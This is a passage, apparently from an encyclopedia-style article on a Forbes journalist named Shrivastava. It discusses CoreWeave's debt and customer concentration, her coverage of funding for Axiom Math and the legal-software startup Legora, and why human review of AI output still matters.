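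CoreWeave's dependence on a few customers makes this more serious. One large customer's failure could affect several loans at once, and would probably come when demand for computing power was weak and used chips were cheap. Long contracts protect CoreWeave from a temporary fall in demand, but only if the customers can afford to honour them. Its $29 billion debt is hard to judge without knowing how much customers have promised to pay, when the loans fall due and how long the chips will remain useful.

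### Axiom Math and Legora

In 2025, Shrivastava also covered funding for Axiom Math, a startup that develops AI for mathematics and raised $64 million, and Legora, a startup that makes AI software for lawyers.

A computer can verify each step of a proof that an AI system writes in a formal language, but someone still has to make sure that it proves the intended statement. Software can check that a case cited in a legal document exists, but a lawyer has to decide whether the case supports the argument. Legora's customers therefore need to include review time when they work out how much the product saves them.

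Sources outside Forbes do not show what Shrivastava reported in 2026, including whether she wrote about OpenAI or the leaders of other AI companies.
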